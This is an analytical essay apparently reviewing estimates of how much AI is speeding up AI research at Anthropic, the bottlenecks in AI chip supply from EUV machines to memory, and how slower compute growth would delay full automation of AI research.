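Code written by AI may also be longer. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for each task, but the trial's data on this covers only ten people using much older models. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it would have been, real output has risen 4.4-fold and the uplift is only about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that length explains most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, then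 rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that.

A more serious problem is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa has seen METR staff use AI to build elaborate tools for viewing a project, or redo an entire statistical analysis for a single check. Researchers may also write more code because it has become more fun. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as handwritten code and half of it is useless, eight times as much code becomes 2.7 times as much useful code, and the uplift falls to 1.6. Anthropic could check both assumptions by having people or models compare samples of old and new code. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. That seems fair for coding alone, but an uplift below 2 seems more plausible than Kwa suggests.

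To convert the uplift into faster progress, Kwa borrows a formula from Greenblatt in which research output depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. With no extra computing power, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83<sup>0.55</sup>, or 1.77 times, as productive. If software provides half of overall progress and larger training runs provide the other half at an unchanged rate, the pace multiplier is

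½ × 1 + ½ × 1.77 ≈ 1.4

This matches METR's result with all developers included, though the agreement could be a coincidence. Kwa's figure is for spring 2026, and METR's covers the whole year to October.

### From a doubled pace to a labour uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's conclusion that the pace of progress has doubled and estimating how much faster researchers must have become. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. She first attributes the whole speed-up to better algorithms, because training compute has not grown faster than before. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. If they provided two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of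 2 to 3 times.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If this compute matters as much as labour, the uplift has to be the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 requires an uplift of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic used to compensate for this by hiring people and adding chips at a steady rate, but sustaining a faster pace requires research labour to grow faster. Cotra estimates that after several months at the faster pace, the uplift must be around 10. An uplift of 10 means that everyone works as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside, which would help far more than a tenfold increase in staff.

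Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the first number. The next table repeats her first two steps for several of METR's results, under the assumptions that algorithms previously provided half of all progress and that AI caused all of the speed-up.

| Pace multiplier | Faster software progress | Labour uplift, equal weights | Labour uplift, labour weight of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
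| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 | 17 |

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 corresponds to uplifts from almost nothing to more than any forecaster would expect from current models. Cotra finds it striking that the calculated answer of 10 is so close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in an emoji poll. But such a poll can't confirm much, and the same calculation could just as reasonably have given other answers.

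The weights add more uncertainty. AI companies' spending suggests labour's weight may be only about one-third. A tripling of software progress would then require an uplift of 3<sup>3</sup>, or 27. Models that still can't do important research without supervision are unlikely to have made Anthropic's researchers 27 times faster. Either progress hasn't doubled, labour's weight is higher than spending suggests, or something other than faster researchers contributed.

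### How much came from extra experiments

A likely candidate is experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which goes into the models themselves, but not in experiment compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. If AI lets a researcher code ten experiments in the time that one used to take, the researcher needs enough compute to run all ten. One researcher METR interviewed said that only ideas and compute still held them back, not code.

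Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula. Let U be the labour uplift and C the factor by which experiment compute exceeds what its earlier growth would have provided. Software progress then speeds up by

U<sup>0.55</sup> × C<sup>0.45</sup>

If each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last, the company gets the most for its money by increasing compute in proportion to the uplift, so that C = U. The combined speed-up is then also U. Measured in doublings, labour contributes 55% of it and compute 45%. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If this figure includes the effect of the extra experiments, AI's direct share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, experiment compute accounts for 36%, and other causes account for the remaining 20%.

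The assumption of a constant cost is doubtful. Anthropic can get more chips for experiments by buying them or by taking them from customers and training runs. It would first take them from the least valuable uses, so each additional chip would cost more. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli acknowledges this. He calculates that AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute.

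That test sets a high bar for the objection, because it asks when AI would get 80% of the part that AI and compute share. AI's share of the whole acceleration is smaller, since 20% has other causes, but it passes one half much sooner. If the cost of an additional unit rises in proportion to C<sup>η</sup>, the most profitable increase in compute is

C = U<sup>0.55/(0.55 + η)</sup>

AI's direct share of the joint effect is then (0.55 + η)/(1 + η). Multiplying this by 80% gives its share of the whole. The last two columns of the table show the combinations of compute and labour that would triple the pace of software progress, which might be needed to double overall progress.

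| Rise in the cost of an extra unit with each doubling of compute | AI's direct share of the acceleration | Experiment compute relative to trend | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 15% | 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 57% | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 100% | 62% | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 150% | 64% | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| So steep that the company adds none | 80% | 1.0 | 7.4 |

AI's share is below one half only if the cost rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. A steeper rise seems likely for a company that also has to serve a fast-growing number of customers. Tadepalli's broader point still holds, because experiment compute accounts for about a fifth of the acceleration even if the cost doubles each time.

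A smaller weight for labour would strengthen Tadepalli's case. With a weight of one-third, AI's direct share would be only 27% at constant cost and 53% if the cost doubled with each doubling of compute. He also considers whether Anthropic was slow to move chips to experiments. AI would get 80% of the joint effect only if, after a whole year, the company had made less than a third of the most profitable increase. He would be shocked by this, since leading companies constantly decide how to divide their chips. His view of how these companies work is reasonable, but he infers what Anthropic did from what would be profitable rather than measuring it.

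METR and Tadepalli may also be assigning the credit differently. If Anthropic added chips for experiments only because AI had made more experiments possible, none of the 80% would have happened without AI, so crediting AI with all of it makes sense. But only the direct effect matters for forecasting progress with a fixed number of chips. In the constant-cost case, an uplift of 3 without extra compute makes software progress 1.8 times as fast. Overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, instead of twice as fast.

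Extra experiments would also bring Cotra's estimate closer to Kwa's. If compute rose along with labour, Anthropic's researchers could have tripled the pace of software progress with an uplift of 3 to 5. Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 for coding in the spring. Some help with other work and better models by October could plausibly have brought the total into that range.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic could have added that much experiment compute. Its 2025 spending suggests that moving every chip from serving customers to research and training that year would have given them only about 1.7 times as much computing power. Moving chips from final training runs to experiments could have added somewhat more. To triple experiment compute relative to its earlier trend, Anthropic would almost certainly have had to get new chips faster than before.

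## Chip supply and how fast it can grow

A single company can get more chips by outbidding other buyers, but all companies together can use only as many as the factories make. Production of AI chips has grown very fast, partly because manufacturers have shifted capacity to them from phone and PC chips. As this capacity runs out, growth will depend on new factories, which take years to build.

An AI processor starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine projects circuit patterns onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch the patterns and add materials, layer by layer. The factory, or fab, then cuts the wafer into processors. Other fabs make memory chips and stack them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly. A packaging plant joins the processor and HBM, and the finished chip goes into a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that fabs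 make the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and that packaging follows about eight weeks later.

### From lithography machine to data centre

The machines that print the finest chip patterns use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. In July, ASML (2026) expected to make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise output by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110 a year. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a record of the July investor call, puts the growth in 2026 alone at more than 45%. Demand has grown faster than output. In October, ASML said its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that some customers wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for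 2028* (2026).

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explained in a March 2026 interview why ASML can't quickly double its output of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. In each machine, a laser hits falling droplets of tin three times each to make them give off EUV light. Mirrors with many nearly perfect thin layers guide the light to the wafer, which has to move very fast and still end up within about a nanometre of the right place. Few people know how to make these parts. The German firm Zeiss, which supplies the mirrors, probably has fewer than a thousand people working on them. After testing a machine in the Netherlands, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

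ASML's most important customer for AI chips is TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The industry names each manufacturing generation after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones, and the main AI chips are now moving to 3 nm. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put TSMC's 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, too little to meet demand.

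In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The budget, $60 to $64 billion, was already a record, and a larger one would not have produced many more wafers soon. TSMC lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free floor on which the machines stand, and has to build more before it can install more machines (Chiam, Xie and Wang, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

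TSMC is adding some of that space. According to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October investor call, the company's second fab in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028. TSMC intends to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that output of the newer 2 nm generation should double in 2027. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, still described the gap between supply and demand as large. He couldn't say whether it would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders.

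Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. All three have effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Micron estimated that the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Each new chip also needs more memory than the last. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips.

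Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new fabs for three or four years. They started building again only after prices had risen, and Patel doesn't expect the new fabs to matter much before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, they have looked for faster ways to add capacity. Micron, for example, bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that makes older kinds of chips. In July, ASML forecast that its sales of systems for memory would rise by more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced processors, which suggests how much memory makers now want to expand.

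Packaging has been easier to expand. TSMC's main method, CoWoS, places the processor and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's capacity grew nearly fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. That capacity may still be too small. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a press report in which the analyst Handel Jones estimated that CoWoS output was about 30% below demand and that TSMC did about 95% of all advanced packaging. But Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for processors it can't make, and that firms such as Amkor and Intel can do some of this work.

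Finally, the chips need buildings and electricity. Patel estimates that the AI chips coming into use in 2026 draw 20 to 30 gigawatts, plus another 20 to 30% for cooling and losses in the power supply. A data centre takes less than a year to build, and Amazon has built some in eight months. Most of the demand for power is in the United States, where 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Patel expects data centres to use 10% of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 3 to 4% now.

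### Which stage limits supply

| Stage | Main suppliers | Time needed to expand | When it limits AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | ASML is already planning its 2028 output | from about 2028 |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | 2 to 3 years for a fab | 2026 and 2027 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 2 years for a fab | 2025 to 2027 |
| Packaging | TSMC | capacity nearly doubled in 2025 | late 2024 and early 2025 |
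| Data centres and power | many | under a year for a building | for a time in 2025 |

Analysts disagree slightly about what currently limits chip supply. In May, Epoch AI named memory as the bottleneck and expected it to remain so through 2027, with processors becoming a more serious problem over the next few years. Chiam and colleagues had named 3 nm processors as the first bottleneck and memory as the next. The difference matters little in practice, because anyone who got more 3 nm wafers would soon run short of HBM. Both shortages arose because TSMC and the memory makers started building fabs too late.

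Patel expects EUV machines to become the limit by 2028 or 2029, and to remain so in 2030, because the new fabs will need them once they open. SemiAnalysis sells supply forecasts, and its two accounts aren't independent of each other. But ASML's October statement supports this view and suggests that the shortage could come even earlier. ASML has some interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but less reason to admit that it can't meet that demand.

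Patel also calculates how many AI chips the machines could make. One gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm processors, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm processors and 170,000 wafers of memory. A 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which comes to 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes

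75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

passes a year. Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines. Patel expects about 700 machines to be in use by the end of the decade, which would allow 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if nobody used them for anything else.

Phones, PCs and ordinary servers will still need some of the machines. Patel also leaves out improvements in the machines, which have more than doubled in capability over their history. So 200 gigawatts is a rough ceiling that could be too high or too low, but it is several times what the industry makes today.

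### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

In 2024 and 2025, AI companies could get more processors without waiting for new fabs. The four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only 11 or 12% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in those years, according to Epoch AI. They could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. They could gain little this way in packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because they already used more than 90% of the supply in 2025.

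The reserve of 3 nm wafers that AI doesn't yet use is shrinking quickly. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. The fivefold rise in AI's share since 2025 overstates the growth in its total wafer use, because chip designers are also moving to 3 nm from older generations, and the newer estimate includes networking chips and ordinary processors for AI servers. On these estimates, an AI company that wants more 3 nm wafers in 2027 will find few that aren't already going to AI.

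Phones account for about 437,000 of the 3 nm wafers made in 2026. Moving a quarter of those wafers to AI would be enough for roughly 700,000 more Rubin chips, or about two gigawatts by Patel's figures. TSMC reported that high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21%. Even if TSMC gave all of its phone business to high-performance computing, that category would grow by less than a third. AI companies could also take capacity from the ordinary servers and PCs in the same category, but TSMC values those customers because their demand is steadier.

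Memory makers are already moving capacity away from consumer products, which is making phones and computers more expensive. Patel said the price of ordinary memory had tripled by March 2026, and estimated that higher memory and storage prices would add about $150 to the cost of making an iPhone. Cheap phones are affected most, because memory makes up more of their cost and their makers have thinner margins to absorb the increase. Patel's analysts saw the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Oppo cutting their output of low-end and mid-range phones by half. Patel thought worldwide phone sales might drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026. Chiam and colleagues expected a smaller fall of 10 to 15% in shipments of consumer devices.

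A 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices such as phones and PCs would free enough wafers to increase the supply of HBM by only about a quarter. Chiam and colleagues calculate that the freed memory would equal nearly 80% of this year's demand for HBM, but they compare the number of bits, and HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. They expect shipments to fall by 10 to 15%, which would allow an increase of about 11 to 16%, and probably less because cheap phones contain little memory.

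Memory makers might not convert the wafers anyway, because ordinary memory has become so expensive that it now earns them about as much as HBM does under existing contracts. Chiam and colleagues expect that AI companies will have to offer more in the next price negotiations, for 2027.

### What happens when the reserve runs out

A simple example shows why this matters for growth. Suppose that AI uses 25% of all leading-edge wafers and doubles its use every year, while the total stays the same. It uses 50% after one year and 100% after two. If each wafer also provides 35% more computing power every year, the computing power of newly made AI chips grows by a factor of

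2 × 1.35 = 2.7

a year. After two years, AI has no more wafers to take from anyone. If new fabs then add 20% more wafers a year, growth falls to

1.2 × 1.35 ≈ 1.6

times a year. Demand hasn't fallen, and neither have fabs or chip designers become less productive. If the fabs had been adding 20% a year from the start, AI's share would have grown more slowly, from 25% to 42% and then 69%, and the slowdown would have come after about 2.7 years instead of two.

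We can update these inputs with current figures, some of them roughly calculated. If a gigawatt takes three and a half EUV machines, the 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI chips made in 2026 occupy 70 to 105 of the roughly 300 machines in use, or about 28% of them at the middle of the range. By this measure AI has more room to grow than its share of 3 nm wafers suggests, because the machines also make older processors and a lot of ordinary memory.

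The number of wafers the industry can make depends on how many machines it has. At the start of 2026 it had 250 to 300. If ASML carries out its July plan, the number of machines will grow by about 24% in 2026, 25% in 2027 and 26% in 2028. Growth would then fall to about 20% in 2029 and 17% in 2030 if ASML kept making 110 machines a year.

No one in this literature publishes a figure for performance per wafer, but two related numbers are close to the 35% in the example. Epoch AI says AI chips provide about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. OpenAI's data centres tripled their power use in both 2024 and 2025 while their computing power grew about fourfold a year, which implies about 33% more computing power per watt each year.

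The last input is how fast AI's use of wafers is growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. Dividing 2.5 by 1.33, the yearly growth in computing power per wafer, shows that AI's use of wafers multiplies by about 1.9 each year.

| | Example | Current figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share at the start | 25% of wafers | about 28% of EUV capacity in 2026 |
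| Yearly growth in AI's use of wafers | 2 times | about 1.9 times |
| Yearly growth in all wafers | none at first, then 20% | about 25% to 2028, then about 20% |
| Yearly gain in performance per wafer | 35% | about 33% |
| When AI would use everything | after 2 years | 2029 |
| Growth in new computing power before | 2.7 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| Growth in new computing power afterwards | 1.6 times a year | about 1.6 times a year |

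On current figures, AI's share of EUV capacity would rise to about 43% in 2027, 65% in 2028 and 99% in 2029. Growth would slow before the share reached 99%, because other industries would pay heavily to keep the last third of capacity. If they succeed, the slowdown comes in 2028 or early 2029, which fits Patel's date. If AI companies can't use capacity outside the 3 nm generation, perhaps because they lack fabs for it, growth could slow soon after 2027.

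AI's use of wafers can't keep growing by a factor of 1.9 a year while the total grows by about a quarter, but it is less certain when the slowdown will come. AI could reach its limit earlier if memory makers don't convert their factories, or later if better machines process more wafers. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new chips has already slowed further since 2024. These signs aren't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Rubin, so the signs don't yet show that the reserve is running out.

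### How much computing power the world would have

When growth in yearly sales of computing power slows, the total in use keeps growing faster than sales for a few years, because each year's sales are still large compared with everything that came before. By the end of 2025, the world had bought computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s (a leading chip of 2023), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although the equivalent of only 12 to 16 million may have been running. The total had tripled in a year, so sales in 2025 came to about 13 million H100-equivalents.

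The next table projects these figures. Sales grow by a factor of 2.5 a year until reallocation ends, and by a factor of 1.6 a year after that. Old chips stay in use.

| End of year | Sales keep growing 2.5 times a year | Reallocation ends after 2028 | Reallocation ends after 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 53 million | 53 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 137 million | 137 million | 137 million |
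| 2028 | 345 million | 345 million | 270 million |
| 2029 | 866 million | 678 million | 483 million |
| 2030 | 2,170 million | 1,210 million | 825 million |

The projected growth for 2026, 2.7 times, is close to the 2.6 times that Epoch AI measured over the latest year. If reallocation ends after 2027, growth in total computing power falls to 2.0 times in 2028, 1.8 in 2029 and 1.7 in 2030. The world would then have about 40 times as much computing power as at the end of 2025, but less than 40% of what it would have had if sales had kept growing at the recent rate.

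The recent growth rate could hardly last until 2030. If the industry makes 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI chips in 2026, and computing power per watt rises 33% a year, it would have to make 250 to 375 gigawatts in 2030 to keep up that rate. Patel's ceiling is 200 gigawatts, even if phone production stops. If reallocation ends after 2028, the industry would need to make about 130 gigawatts in 2030, below that ceiling.

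A leading company can still increase its computing power faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half. The rest served, among other things, smaller AI companies and the systems that choose what people see on social media. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power has recently grown threefold a year, slower than Anthropic's.

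In Epoch AI's example, these two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years. The projections above leave less time because the total grows more slowly. If reallocation ends after 2027, the two companies would use 30% of the total at the end of 2026, 47% a year later and 95% at the end of 2028. Even if reallocation lasts a year longer, they would reach 74% in 2028 and 100% during 2029. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI chips and presumably won't let these two companies use them all, so the two should reach their limit earlier.

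AI companies can therefore get more chips from two sources, the manufacturing capacity that still makes other kinds of chip and the AI chips that other people use. If the leading companies kept growing at recent rates, they would largely exhaust both by 2028 or 2029.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

Suppliers have repeatedly raised their plans. In March, Patel thought ASML would reach little more than 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade, even if it expanded very aggressively. Four months later, ASML was looking into making about 110 in 2028. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reports that, after meeting ASML's finance chief, JPMorgan analysts expected the company to look for ways to make even more. On 8 September, ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

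A change in ASML's yearly output has a proportionally smaller effect on the total number of machines, because fabs keep them for many years. If ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028, the world will have about 750 at the end of 2030, 7% more than Patel expected. If ASML instead keeps raising output by 30% a year, the world will have about 860. In that case, new computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of 1.6.

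AI companies could afford a faster expansion. The three and a half EUV machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while a data centre of that size, with its chips, costs about $50 billion. Epoch AI reports that large customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Prepayment helps because the customer bears the loss if demand collapses. Nvidia got a large share of TSMC's 3 nm wafers partly by placing early orders that it couldn't cancel. Higher prices also encourage investment, and TechNode reported that TSMC planned to charge up to 15% more for 3 nm production in the second half of 2026. Neither higher prices nor prepayment can do much to shorten the two years it takes to build a fab, so they would mostly affect supply after 2028.

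New manufacturers could add fabs. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip project called Terafab, and Musk wants a fab that processes a million wafers a month, more than any existing one. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of this capacity, but insists on running any shared factory itself. Patel thinks Musk could probably build the cleanroom in a year or two, but not quickly develop a manufacturing process to use in it. A partnership with TSMC would solve that problem, but EUV machines would still be in short supply, and Terafab, Samsung and Intel would all have to buy them from ASML. China is trying to develop its own EUV machines, and Patel expects it to have working ones by 2030 but not to make many of them.

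Better designs may be the most promising way around the shortage, because they need no new factories. Nvidia makes its Hopper and Blackwell chips with nearly the same process, but Patel says Blackwell can run some large models about 20 times faster at a given response speed. Most of the gain comes from faster connections between chips. The speedup helps explain why capacity for running AI agents has recently grown much faster than computing power. It would also let a company run more automated researchers, but it would help less with experiments that need a lot of raw computation. Memory makers also hope to build memory cells in vertical layers around the end of the decade. This would give many more bits for each pass through an EUV machine, but the makers would first have to replace much of the equipment in their fabs.

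AI companies could also use the many older 7 nm fabs that still exist. Patel thinks this could happen if computing power becomes valuable enough, but the chips would use more electricity and lose a lot of time sending data to one another.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Chip manufacturers have been through many booms that ended with half-empty factories. TSMC's yearly investment passed its previous peak only in 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. Patel describes a chain in which each company orders a little less than its customer asks for, because it doesn't quite believe the customer's forecast. According to 张, analysts expect TSMC to invest $75 billion in 2027 on average, and one forecast is as high as $90 billion. Those figures are 21 to 45% above the middle of the 2026 range. TSMC has said only that it will invest significantly more in 2026 to 2028 than in the previous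 three years.

Power seems a less serious obstacle than it did in 2025. Patel's firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, which have orders from data centres for hundreds of gigawatts. Some developers use ship engines or fuel cells where they can't get a large turbine or a connection to the grid. These cost more, but by Patel's figures, doubling the price of electricity would only raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50. Workers may be harder to find. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas had about 5,000 people on it at its peak, so building 100 gigawatts in the same way would take about 400,000. Patel expects factories in Asia to assemble more of each data centre in advance, which would reduce that number.

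A shortage of money could stop the expansion before a shortage of machines does. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. This spending already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. At $50 billion a gigawatt, making full use of Patel's 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion a year. Spending would have to grow by nearly 80% a year to reach that by 2030, up from about 70% recently. Even the 130 gigawatts in the middle projection would cost about $6.5 trillion. Investors would pay this only if AI were already earning enormous sums. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but no company has sustained growth like that for long.

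If spending on chips stopped growing after 2027, computing power would still grow, because companies would keep buying new chips every year and each dollar would buy about 30% more computing power than the year before. The world would have about 570 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, roughly four times the number at the end of 2027. Annual growth would slow to about 1.8 times in 2028 and 1.5 times in 2030.

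## How slower growth in computing power would delay automation

A slowdown in chip supply would delay full automation of AI research only if it began before AI companies reached that point. The length of the delay would depend on how much more progress was needed when the slowdown began, and on whether software could keep improving at the same pace with fewer new chips.

### A worked example

Suppose that full automation needs 3 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, counted from the end of 2026. Nobody knows the true figure. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year, so 3 OOMs are about three years of progress at the historical pace. If computing power and software efficiency each grow at a constant rate, the wait in years is

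OOMs needed ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(yearly compute growth × yearly software growth)

Leading companies have recently multiplied their computing power by about 4 each year. If their software also becomes 3 times more efficient each year, their effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude then take 2.8 years, and full automation comes in late 2029.

AI might double the speed of software research. A year would then bring two years' worth of improvements, making software 9 times more efficient, and full automation would come at the end of 2028. Overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast as before, a smaller speed-up than METR's main estimate for Anthropic.

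Compute growth might instead fall to 1.6 times a year, the rate at which new computing power would grow once AI companies could take no more wafers from other industries. Software research would probably slow too, because researchers would get fewer additional experiments each year. If research staff grow 2.5 times a year and matter as much as experiment compute, growth in total research input would fall from √(4 × 2.5), or 3.2 times a year, to √(1.6 × 2.5), or 2 times. That means 40% fewer doublings a year. If software also gets 40% fewer doublings, its yearly gain would fall from 3 times to 1.9 times, and full automation would come in 2033.

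| | Compute growth | Software growth | Wait for 2 OOMs | For 3 OOMs | For 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 4 | 3 | 1.9 years (2028) | 2.8 years (2029) | 3.7 years (2030) |
| AI speeds up software | 4 | 9 | 1.3 years (2028) | 1.9 years (2028) | 2.6 years (2029) |
| Compute slows | 1.6 | 3 | 2.9 years (2029) | 4.4 years (2031) | 5.9 years (2032) |
| Compute and software slow | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 years (2031) | 6.2 years (2033) | 8.3 years (2035) |
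| Compute slows, AI speeds up software | 1.6 | 9 | 1.7 years (2028) | 2.6 years (2029) | 3.5 years (2030) |

At recent rates, each OOM takes 11 months. If compute and software both slow, each takes 25 months, so an error in the estimated number of OOMs left before full automation shifts the date by more than twice as much. In the last row, AI speeds up software research enough to more than offset the slower growth in compute, and full automation comes slightly earlier than at recent rates. That row assumes that AI can double the speed of software research without the extra experiments that more chips would allow, which many people doubt.

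Forecasters' dates for automating AI research imply very different amounts of growth in effective compute. Lifland and colleagues get a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 just by extending the recent pace of progress. At twice the historical pace, effective compute would grow by about 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in 2027. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions and puts automation of more than 99% of AI research in late 2032. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, it would increase by more than 6 OOMs before then.

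In the table, the slowdown also starts immediately, while projections of chip supply put it in 2028 or 2029. In the next table, compute grows by a factor of 4 a year until the end of 2028 and by a factor of 1.6 a year after that. The last column assumes that AI keeps software growing by a factor of 9 a year from the end of 2026, even after compute growth slows.

| OOMs needed | No slowdown | Only compute slows | Compute and software slow | Compute slows, AI speeds up software |
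|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 3 | 2029 | 2030 | 2030 | 2028 |
| 4 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2029 |
| 6 | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 | 2031 |

If automation is 3 orders of magnitude away, a slowdown in the growth of computing power at the end of 2028 delays it by between five months and a year. If it is 6 orders of magnitude away, the delay is two to four and a half years. The second delay is longer because most of the progress needed comes after the slowdown, whereas in the first case most of it comes before.

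Growth of 1.6-fold a year may also be too low for a leading company, which can take a growing share of the world's chips for a few years. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model has computing power growing about 2.8-fold a year, regardless of how fast AI progresses. At that rate, with software improving 3-fold a year, 3 OOMs take 3.2 years.

A revision to the AI Futures Project's forecast suggests that computing power has a moderate effect on when automation arrives. When the project replaced its AI 2027 timelines model in December 2025, the new model put the coding milestone about five years later. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff accounted for about one year of the change, and treating experiment compute as an input to software research accounted for about another. The largest part, about two years, came from expecting less help from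 AI before coding was fully automated. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo still expected growth in training compute and staff to slow (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

### If progress depends entirely on compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the most pessimistic assumption about software research, which is that progress depends only on experiment compute. Adding researchers, human or AI, would then make no difference. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion.

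Let A be the quality of a company's algorithms, C its training compute and E its experiment compute. A model's time horizon depends on A × C, its effective compute. The company improves its algorithms at a rate

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1 − β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

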